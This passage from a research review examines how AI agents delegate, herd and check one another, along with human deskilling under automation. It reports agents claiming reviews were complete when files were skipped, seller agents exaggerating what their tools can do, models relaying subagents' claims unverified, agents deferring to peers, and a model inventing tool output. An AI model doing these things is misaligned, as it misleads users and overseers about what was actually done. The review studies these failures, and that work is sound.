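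This is strong evidence against a general claim that delegation makes errors harder to catch. Wang and Mannby's task required one careful reading of a small folder, which the strong model did well alone. But when the same kind of model had to read hundreds of files in Smyth and colleagues' task, it often skipped some of the material. Dividing the files among subagents reduced the amount each had to read and could skip.

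Delegation did make the remaining gaps less visible. Among reviews that missed a file, the share that claimed to be complete or did not mention the omission rose from 81 to 94 percent. The number of these misleading reviews still fell, from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews missed a file. Smyth and colleagues do not establish why disclosure became rarer, but the main agent may be passing on its subagents' accounts of what they read. The researchers cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, which states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

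### Choosing a delegate by its own claims

If the quality of the reader matters so much, the delegating agent should choose a good one. That is fairly easy inside a single product, where the developer selects the models. An agent searching a public directory may have only the other agents' descriptions of themselves to judge by.

In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a choice among ten delegates whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45. Choosing at random gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the delegate that claimed the highest quality gave only 0.55, because this always selected one of the three that exaggerated. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95. Prakash calls this failure of self-reported quality the provenance paradox.

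The result follows from the numbers used in the simulation. Exaggeration does this much damage only if it makes poor delegates appear better than all the good ones. Prakash varied the share of dishonest delegates, the size of their exaggeration and the number of delegates. Choosing delegates by their claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations. The claims could still be useful when few delegates exaggerated or the exaggerations were small.

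A test with real models adds little evidence. Three versions of Claude answered ten questions, and the worst, which had instructions to keep its answers very short, claimed the highest quality. Choosing a model by these claims gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for choosing at random. But choosing the model that was actually best also gave 9.3, so the test could hardly show any benefit from choosing well.

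Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Toolflation*. They set up markets with real tools for collecting data from Amazon and Instagram, and ran every tool in advance to learn which questions it could answer. Selling agents wrote the tools' descriptions and could revise them over 19 rounds. They were told only to get their tool chosen more often. Claude Code and Codex acted as buyers and saw only the descriptions.

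With all five models tested as sellers, tool descriptions came to include information that the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models, this did little harm to buyers. Their success rate never ended more than seven points below where it started, and in most of these markets it rose because the longer descriptions also contained useful detail. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, however, the descriptions became so similar that buyers usually took the first tool listed. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent that random choice would give. On Instagram questions, it fell from 77 to 40 percent.

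Adding one sentence to the instructions for Gemini's sellers, telling them to claim only what their tools returned, made their exaggeration mild again. Buyers cannot rely on a seller having that instruction, because the seller's owner writes the instructions and profits from leaving it out.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) explains the incentive with the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about markets where only sellers know the quality of their goods. Buyers who cannot tell good from bad will pay only for average quality. Good sellers then leave, the average falls, and buyers offer still less. Tang and colleagues held prices equal and kept every seller in the market, so they observed buyers' confusion but not good sellers leaving.

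Their buyers also had no record of how the tools had performed. Bo and colleagues found that newer models mostly follow such a record, which suggests the buyers would have chosen better with one. But somebody has to check past results to produce the record, and an agent that accepts whatever its delegates return will never learn which of them to trust.

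## Why agreement among agents can mislead

An agent with no record of its delegates' past work can still ask several of them the same question and see whether they agree. Their agreement is good evidence if they reached the answer separately. According to Premise 3, though, agents often share weaknesses or information. Similar models make correlated errors, and even agents that reason perfectly can agree on a wrong answer because each has seen what the others chose.

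### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose a series of agents must say whether a heat pump is reliable, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agent reads a different test report, which points to the right answer two times in three. It also sees the earlier agents' answers, but not their reports.

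Agent 1 follows its own report because it has no other information. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's report from its answer. If agent 2's own report agrees, agent 2 gives the same answer. If not, the two reports cancel out and agent 2 chooses at random.

Suppose both agents answer "reliable", and agent 3 then reads an unfavourable report. The odds that the pump is reliable are

2 × 5/4 × 1/2 = 5/4

The factor of 2 comes from agent 1's answer, because a favourable report is twice as likely if the pump is reliable. Agent 2's answer is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin flip. Agent 2 would have repeated "reliable" 5/6 of the time if the pump was reliable and 4/6 of the time if it was not, which gives a factor of 5/4. Agent 3's own unfavourable report contributes the factor of 1/2. The resulting odds of 5 to 4 mean a 56 percent probability that the pump is reliable, so agent 3 should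 answer "reliable" despite its own report.

Agent 3 would have given the same answer after a favourable report, so agent 4 learns nothing from that answer. Agent 4 is then in the same position as agent 3 and also copies, as does every later agent, a pattern called an information cascade.

If the pump really is reliable, the chances for the first two answers are:

- both right: 2/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/9
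- both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9
- one of each: 2/9

When the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. The group therefore locks onto the wrong answer with probability (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7. The chance that a cascade has begun by the tenth agent is over 99.9 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the answer is wrong |
| :- | :- |
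| One agent alone | 33.3% |
| A long sequence of agents that see earlier answers | 28.6% |
| Majority of 3 separate answers | 25.9% |
| Majority of 11 separate answers | 12.2% |
| Majority of 101 separate answers | 0.03% |

Agents answering in sequence do worse than three agents voting separately, however long the sequence is. Someone who sees 999 identical answers from such a sequence should be only 71 percent confident in them, because they contain no more evidence than the two answers that started the cascade.

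No agent in the sequence made a mistake. Agent 3 would be right less often if it ignored the earlier answers, but later agents would then learn something from its choice. If undecided agents always followed their own reports instead of flipping a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that overconfident people can help a group by acting on their own information. A 2010 meta-study cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found that people in laboratory experiments rely on their own information more than is best for them, which may make cascades less common among people than the theory predicts.

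Agents avoid the problem if they pass on their reports as well as their answers, because the evidence then accumulates and later agents eventually settle on the right answer. Even a long cascade is easy to break. In the example, publishing one more unfavourable report would make the next agent follow its own report again.

The order in which agents answer also matters. If the first agent is even slightly better informed than the rest, every later agent should copy it, and the group's answer depends on a single report. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which limits this effect. A developer who shows the strongest model's answer to all the other agents may get their agreement without any new evidence.

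The model assumes that agents can give only one of two answers. When they can express any degree of confidence, small differences in what they have read usually show up in their answers, and a cascade is much less likely. In practice, agents often give reasons as well. The model fits best where software accepts only a verdict, such as "approve" or "reject", from each agent in turn.

### Popular songs in separate worlds

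In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided participants into separate "worlds". In most worlds, people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song, and an early lead tended to grow. Different songs became popular in different worlds.

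In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) at Cornell and Stanford repeated the experiment with language-model agents. They used 48 newly generated songs, so the agents could not have seen them in training. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It then picked four songs by title, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one.

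The experiment ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations, which showed the model's independent preferences. In each of the other 16, 720 agents acted in turn and saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of those 16 worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent choices when agents could see the counts. On a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the average shift was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and four times when the songs were also listed in order of popularity. When the list was ordered, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

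People's choices recovered from bad starts more reliably than the models' choices did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. With the ordered list, the average correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The models' correlations rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with the ordered list the average change was close to zero.

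Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a rough benchmark because the people listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded them instead of recommending them. They say a matched human experiment is still needed. Choosing a song also has no right answer, so the experiment shows that agents abandoned the choices they would have made independently, but not that they became less accurate.

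More capable models strayed less, but even they did not reliably correct themselves. With the ordered list, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far as people did. Newer models are more capable than all 13 in the study, so they may herd less.

One reason may be that the counts influenced which lyrics the agents read. Agents could not recommend a song that none of them had picked by title, however good its lyrics were. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear. An agent that opens only the most cited search results could similarly miss contrary evidence.

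Agents can also make similar choices without seeing one another's. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* simulated cryptocurrency trading by agents that could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Their average profits did not improve systematically. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore not enough to make their answers independent if they all read the same sources.

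### When debate produces agreement

Developers sometimes have agents debate. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then revises its own answer. After several rounds, the agents vote. Unlike agents in a cascade, they can see one another's arguments, so a good argument might persuade the rest.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies of the same small model over three rounds. They compared debate with self-correction, in which each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others'. Both procedures ended in a vote. One test used hard arithmetic problems, and the other used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

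| Model and test | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: self-correction | Agreement: debate | Agreement: self-correction |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
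| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate never beat self-correction, although both Llama differences could be due to chance, and the models had to process 2 to 3.5 times as much text. For Qwen and Llama, debate increased agreement without improving accuracy. Anyone who judged the Qwen teams by how much they agreed on the multiple-choice questions would have trusted the less accurate arrangement.

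Some of the accuracy lost in debate probably came from the extra text rather than from peer influence. Ministral agents agreed less on arithmetic as they debated, yet they abandoned 70 percent of their correct answers. When the agents instead saw reasoning about unrelated problems, their accuracy was 31.3 percent, also well below their accuracy with self-correction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna count how often at least one agent had the right answer but the vote chose another. On the multiple-choice test, this happened in 24 percent of cases for Llama. This figure overstates how much knowledge the teams discarded, because at least one of ten agents guessing independently among four options would be right 94 percent of the time.

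*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate may not help. In the paper's model, an agent becomes more confident in an answer each time a peer gives it, without judging whether the peer is right. Right and wrong answers then spread in proportion to how common they already are, so the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. A process like this is called a martingale.

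Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 percent of the time. If they vote before any copying and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. An agent that copies a randomly chosen peer is still right 60 percent of the time, but if copying has made all five answers identical, the vote is also right only 60 percent of the time. Copying therefore removes the benefit of having five agents, even though it makes no individual agent less accurate.

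In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five Qwen agents that voted without debating answered 76.9 percent of questions correctly on average. The best of nine debate arrangements averaged 73.8 percent, and a single agent averaged 72.1 percent. The vote's entire lead over the best debate arrangement came from two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, debate did as well as the vote or slightly better. The results are good evidence that researchers should compare debate with a simple vote, but not that discussion is always harmful.

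Debate can help when agents give more weight to better answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that beliefs move towards the right answer if agents give more weight to more confident peers and more confident agents are more likely to be right. The models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study were extremely overconfident, so their stated confidence would have been a poor guide to accuracy. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that the gains from debate also depend on whether a correct proposal is available at the start.

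*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from groups of three agents working on a logic puzzle. Discussion raised the average member's score for every model tested. This is an easier standard than beating a vote, since a vote can also beat the average member. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group finished below that agent's initial score in about half the runs. Human groups did this at least as often, though only 96 of them started that way. The agents followed majorities more often than people did and were less likely to bring up a choice that only one member had made.

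### Why one level of trust does not fit every case

One possible remedy for agents that copy too readily is to make them more suspicious. Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show why this can help in one situation and hurt in another.

In one experiment, a listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported on it, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but their reports partly overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest scouts. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, stayed near 85 percent.

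In the other experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something that the others did not, and these separate facts together showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, because they followed the misleading facts they had in common.

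Suspicion helps the listener because the source that keeps contradicting the others is the liar. In the group discussion, the agent that disagrees may instead have a decisive fact, which the others will reject if they distrust anyone who stands alone.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the shared facts make option A three times as likely as option B to be the better one. One agent then reports a fact that an honest agent would find 90 percent of the time if B is better and 10 percent of the time if A is. A listener that fully trusts this agent should multiply the odds for B by nine, which makes B the better choice with 75 percent probability. If the listener instead thinks there is a one in four chance that the agent is a liar who would report the fact in any case, the odds for B rise by a factor of only

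(0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 2.8

That is not quite enough to overcome the 3 to 1 in favour of A. Staying with A is sensible if a quarter of such agents really do lie, but a mistake if they are all honest.

Besides the problem of distrust, agents often never mention the decisive facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them now old, on 65 tasks that divided the facts among agents. Groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. When every agent had to disclose everything it knew in its opening message, on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 93 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models could use the facts, and accepted them, once an agent had stated them.

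People have the same difficulty. A 2012 meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, human groups were right 39 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 60 percent for people who had all the facts.

Li and colleagues also told some agents to act as adversaries. With one adversary among four agents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a few tasks rose from 23 to 49 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31 percent. Disagreement can stop a group from settling on an answer too early, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well.

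Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the trade-off in 23 open models between resistance (how often a model kept a right answer when all its peers gave the same wrong one) and receptivity (how often it corrected a wrong answer when all its peers were right). They tried five instructions meant to make models conform less, each requiring an immediate answer. On a broad test of knowledge, the instruction that most improved resistance raised it by 7.9 percentage points but cut receptivity by 15.3. Even an instruction to judge each answer on its merits raised resistance by 4.9 points and cut receptivity by 10.7.

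Asking models to work through the question before answering instead raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often derive the answer. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recalled facts. Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, so the result needs a new test. It is plausible, though, because a derivation gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers, whereas an instruction only changes how much weight the model gives those peers.

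Without such evidence, agents may rely on weaker cues. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied an agent that combines its peers' views into one decision. Its accuracy fell as more peers opposed the right answer, as those peers became more capable, and as their arguments grew longer.

A better rule is to doubt a source when others who saw the same thing contradict it, not just because no one else makes the same claim. The listener can apply this rule to the scouts because their reports overlap. In the group discussion, only one member has seen the decisive fact, so the others' silence is not evidence against it. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs to know what each source has read, and an answer alone does not include that information.

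## Whether delegation erodes the ability to check

An agent that knows what each of its sources has read must still be able to judge the evidence. According to Premise 4, relying on others weakens that ability. The idea comes from studies of deskilling, which is when people lose an ability because a machine has taken over the task and they no longer practice it. A deskilled person may miss an error even if they have all the evidence and intend to check it.

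The experiments on automation bias tested people while they had an aid, so the results could not show whether the underlying skill had faded. To find that out, researchers have to test people after taking the aid away.

### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the manual flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft whose computers manage the navigation.

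The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the display that tells them how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. Without the navigation computer, they had to work out their position from radio beacons and charts, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must climb away, and 6 then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

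Casner and colleagues also ran a test closer to error checking. They switched off the system that warns of instrument faults and made the pilot's altimeter give a false reading, while another altimeter in the cockpit kept working. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeter or mentioned it. Seven of those 11 left their assigned altitude, as did all five of the other pilots. The pilots' ability to notice a problem had apparently survived better than their ability to find its cause. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their regular training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

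The study had not tested the same pilots earlier or compared them with a group that had flown without automation, so it shows what these pilots could not do but not how much skill they had lost. An older experiment makes decay a likely explanation. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

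Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind-wandering also may not have caused the errors, since weaker navigators may simply be people whose minds wander more.

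### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without it, some before AI came into routine use and some after. According to Sánchez, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

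AI may not have been the only thing that changed between the two periods. The patients may have differed, the doctors may have been busier, or detection may already have been falling. Once AI was available, the procedures done without it may also have involved a different mix of cases. Comparing these doctors with similar doctors who had no AI during the same months would have shown how much detection would have changed anyway.

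The mix of patients can greatly affect detection rates. In Norway, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56 percent of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, 30 percent of those with symptoms and 16 percent of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If these rates applied in Poland, about 22 of every 100 patients would have to be symptom cases instead of surveillance cases to lower detection by 6 points. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the drop.

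The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a trial that followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

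| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced group's apparent remaining gain is mostly due to doctors with higher detection rates performing more of the final procedures. If each doctor had returned to his or her original rate, the group's rate would have been 35.8 percent.

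The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Several of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Doctors also estimated polyp sizes by eye, which is less reliable than laboratory confirmation of an adenoma.

The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the AI, may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

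A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss. The evidence on deskilling in endoscopy is therefore one study with a worrying result but a weak design, and two that found no decline. Deskilling matters for checking because a doctor can catch a polyp the AI has missed only by finding it unaided.

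### When skill collapses and when it persists

If delegation does wear away skill, the loss could feed on itself, since a less skilled person has more reason to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. It describes someone who faces many similar tasks, does some and gives the rest to an AI system. Two quantities change over time:

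change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f × d × s]

change in delegation = r × d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here s is the person's skill and a is the AI's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the share of tasks delegated. The constant f sets how fast unused skill fades, and r sets how fast habits change. The factors s(1 − s) and d(1 − d) keep s and d between 0 and 1.

The main terms of the model are in the square brackets. In the first equation, skill grows faster when the person still does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. It shrinks faster when more tasks are delegated and the person has more to forget. In the second, (1 − s)² is the person's expected error and (1 − a)² is the AI's. Delegation rises when the AI's expected error is smaller than the person's and falls when it is larger.

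Suppose the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and f is 2. If the person delegates half the tasks, the growth term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the fading term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the person's skill falls. The AI is now more skilled, so the person delegates more and their skill falls further. If the person delegates only a fifth of the tasks, growth is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and fading is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the person's skill rises. They become more skilled than the AI and delegate less.

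The system therefore has two stable end points, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the share of delegation that separates them is

(1 − a) / (1 − a + f × a)

which is one third in this example. Below it, skill persists, and above it, skill collapses. For people with other levels of skill, the boundary is a curve. The less skilled someone is, the less delegation it takes to start the collapse. A better AI lowers the boundary for everyone. When both the AI and the person have a skill of 0.8, delegating just over a ninth of the tasks is enough.

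The collapse happens only if delegation responds to performance. When the delegated share d is fixed, skill settles at (1 − d) / (1 − d + f × d). With f = 2, a person who delegates half the tasks ends up with a skill of one third, and one who delegates a fifth ends up with two thirds.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse with it than without it, even if delegation helps at first. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that practice without AI always leads to perfect skill in the end, while the AI's skill stays fixed below perfection. If the AI were better than any person could become, delegating could improve results indefinitely, although the person would still lose the ability to check them.

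Nobody has fitted the model to real people, and Huang and Vishnoi offer it as an illustration of what can happen rather than a forecast. In one variation, people learn something from the AI's work, and their skill settles above zero. In another, people overestimate the AI, which makes collapse more likely. The second variation is closest to a delegation chain, where the delegator often does not find out that a result was wrong.

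The colonoscopy studies hardly test the model. It predicts that skill falls during heavy delegation, as the Polish study reported, and recovers when the AI is taken away and delegation drops to zero, so it would fit the Norwegian result as well. A proper test would need to follow people for years while they chose for themselves how much to delegate.

### Why an AI model does not get rusty

The argument so far assumes a brain that changes with use. A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not alter them. A document reader that has delegated a thousand files can read the next one as well as it could at the start. Text in its context may affect its behavior during one job, but a new job can start with a clean context. Premise 4, in the form that applies to pilots, is therefore false for AI agents.

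An agent may reason worse when help is available, even if it doesn't use that help. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model solved 66 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems without tools, but 58 percent when it was offered a tool for running code, even though it never used the tool. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so removing the tool would restore the better performance.

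This effect depends on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two agent programs, each tested with two models on two sets of problems. Accuracy usually fell in one program and usually rose in the other. In one pairing, the agent gave 116 correct answers in 120 attempts without tools and 104 with them. But it solved every problem at least once with tools, whereas without them it failed one problem on every attempt.

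Tools can also improve answers while making the reasoning behind them worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gave models a code tool for competition mathematics, which raised accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. But in direct comparisons of the reasoning, models without the tool won up to 41.5 percent more often. Models with the tool made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unstated assumptions. An agent that receives such a solution is more likely to get the right answer, but the reasoning is less useful for checking it.

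None of these effects grows with practice. An AI system becomes worse at checking over time only if something other than the model's own use changes. The developer might train the model differently, a designer might replace it with a weaker one, or its human supervisors might lose their own skill.

### When training rewards reliance

Training changes a model's weights and can weaken a skill the model no longer needs. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on worked solutions that used a code tool, then tested it on hard mathematics problems with the tool removed.

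| Training of the small model | Correct without the tool | Answers cut off at the length limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No further training | 54.3% | 0% |
| Solutions with the tool only | 34.1% | 44% |
| Solutions with and without the tool | 49.0% | 19% |

After the tool-only training, the model often behaved as though it still had the tool. It wrote programs it could not run, made up their output and continued from there until it reached its length limit. A longer limit might have let it get some of these answers right, so the drop of 20 points probably reflects both lost reasoning ability and this habit. Both make the model less reliable for anyone using it without the tool.

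Including solutions that did not use the tool in the training recovered most of the loss. Cheng and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward for right answers. The finished model solved 71.3 percent of the problems with the tool and 58.5 percent without it, slightly more than it had solved unaided before any of this training. A larger model also kept or improved its unaided performance on all five mathematics tests.

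Work on other training methods supports the same conclusion. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports that models trained to use tools under a more precise reward system scored within 0.3 points of their starting level on a school mathematics test when the tools were removed. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) penalised models for using a tool on easy problems. With tools disabled, their model beat an ordinary tool-trained model by 4.8 points on a competition test. *SKILL0* (2026) similarly argues that a model never has to learn what written instructions contain if it always has them in view during training, so its method gradually withdraws them.

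These experiments show that training with help can reduce what a model does without it, and that good training can prevent this. The help came from tools and instructions rather than other agents. Training an orchestrator only on jobs where it delegates the reading would plausibly weaken its own reading, but none of these studies tested this.

Training could also teach a model not to check, even if it still has the ability. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. The article cites no comparison between otherwise identical models with and without that training, which would be needed to confirm the cause.

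Training could teach an orchestrator to skip checks that it later needs. Suppose it earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 0.02 points for the time it takes to check a subagent's report. The subagents are wrong once in 100 reports, and a check catches 90 percent of their errors. Each check then gains 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 points on average, which is less than the penalty, so training favours accepting reports unchecked. If a customer later connects the orchestrator to subagents that are wrong once in ten reports, a check gains 0.09 points on average, more than four times the penalty. But the orchestrator has already learned to accept reports. Because its weights are fixed, it doesn't forget how to check, but it also can't learn through experience that its new subagents need more checking.

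The same reasoning suggests that training can also teach the opposite habit, and some evidence supports this. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) trained small models to search for information instead of relying on memory, then gave them summaries containing made-up claims. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for an untrained model and 18.7 for a distilled one, which had learned by imitating a larger model. This is the most relevant of the training experiments because a faulty summariser is similar to the document reader in the heat-pump example, although it involved only small models.

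### Cheaper models where the evidence is read

A system can lose its ability to check even when every model in it stays the same. Suppose the school's research agent first reads evaluations itself, and its designer later gives that work to a cheaper document reader. The research agent is as capable as before, but it no longer reads page 61. Wang and Mannby found that a weaker reader can let through many errors that the stronger model would have caught.

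Delegation can even override correct information the system already has. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model had the right value of an identifier in its memory, but a search subagent returned a wrong one, and a second subagent used the wrong value to calculate the final answer. In other cases, the searches found nothing and the model returned an empty answer to a question it might have answered correctly from memory. These individual examples show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

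Designers may move more and more of the reading to cheap models as they come to trust their systems, but this is only a conjecture. If their tests rarely contained the kind of error a weak model misses, the cheaper system would seem just as good, which would give them a motive to switch. This resembles the feedback in Huang and Vishnoi's model, with the designer's confidence in place of the person's habit.

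Delegation resembles deskilling only until someone discovers the problem. A designer can then restore the chain's full reading ability at once by putting the stronger model back, whereas a pilot has to practise to regain lost skill. Cheap models also improve, so the reader in a chain may become better than the model it replaced, even if it is never the best available.

### People who no longer do the work

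People who supervise AI agents can lose skills they stop practicing. If the school's manager stops reading evaluations because the assistant reads them, the manager may become slower to ask whether the schools in a study had also been insulated. A programmer who reviews code from agents but seldom writes any may also become slower to notice a subtle fault.

The evidence that delegation erodes the ability to check is indirect. Casner and colleagues' study of pilots comes closest, since supervising an automated cockpit largely means noticing when it is wrong and finding out why. Huang and Vishnoi cite several studies of AI help with writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better at first but later remembered less or scored worse without the help. Those studies tested how well people did the work themselves. Judging someone else's work draws on some of the same knowledge, but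 people who have become slower at doing the work may still judge it well. None of this research tracked how many of the agents' errors supervisors of AI agents caught over time.

Beginners may never acquire the skill that experienced people risk losing. The pilots had all received considerable training in flying by hand before they came to depend on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings may not hold if future pilots receive less. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, beginners are also the most vulnerable. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no such harm, but each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, and most then did only about 100 with it, so this is weak evidence about reviewers who have worked with AI agents from the first day.

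## How errors build up across a whole system

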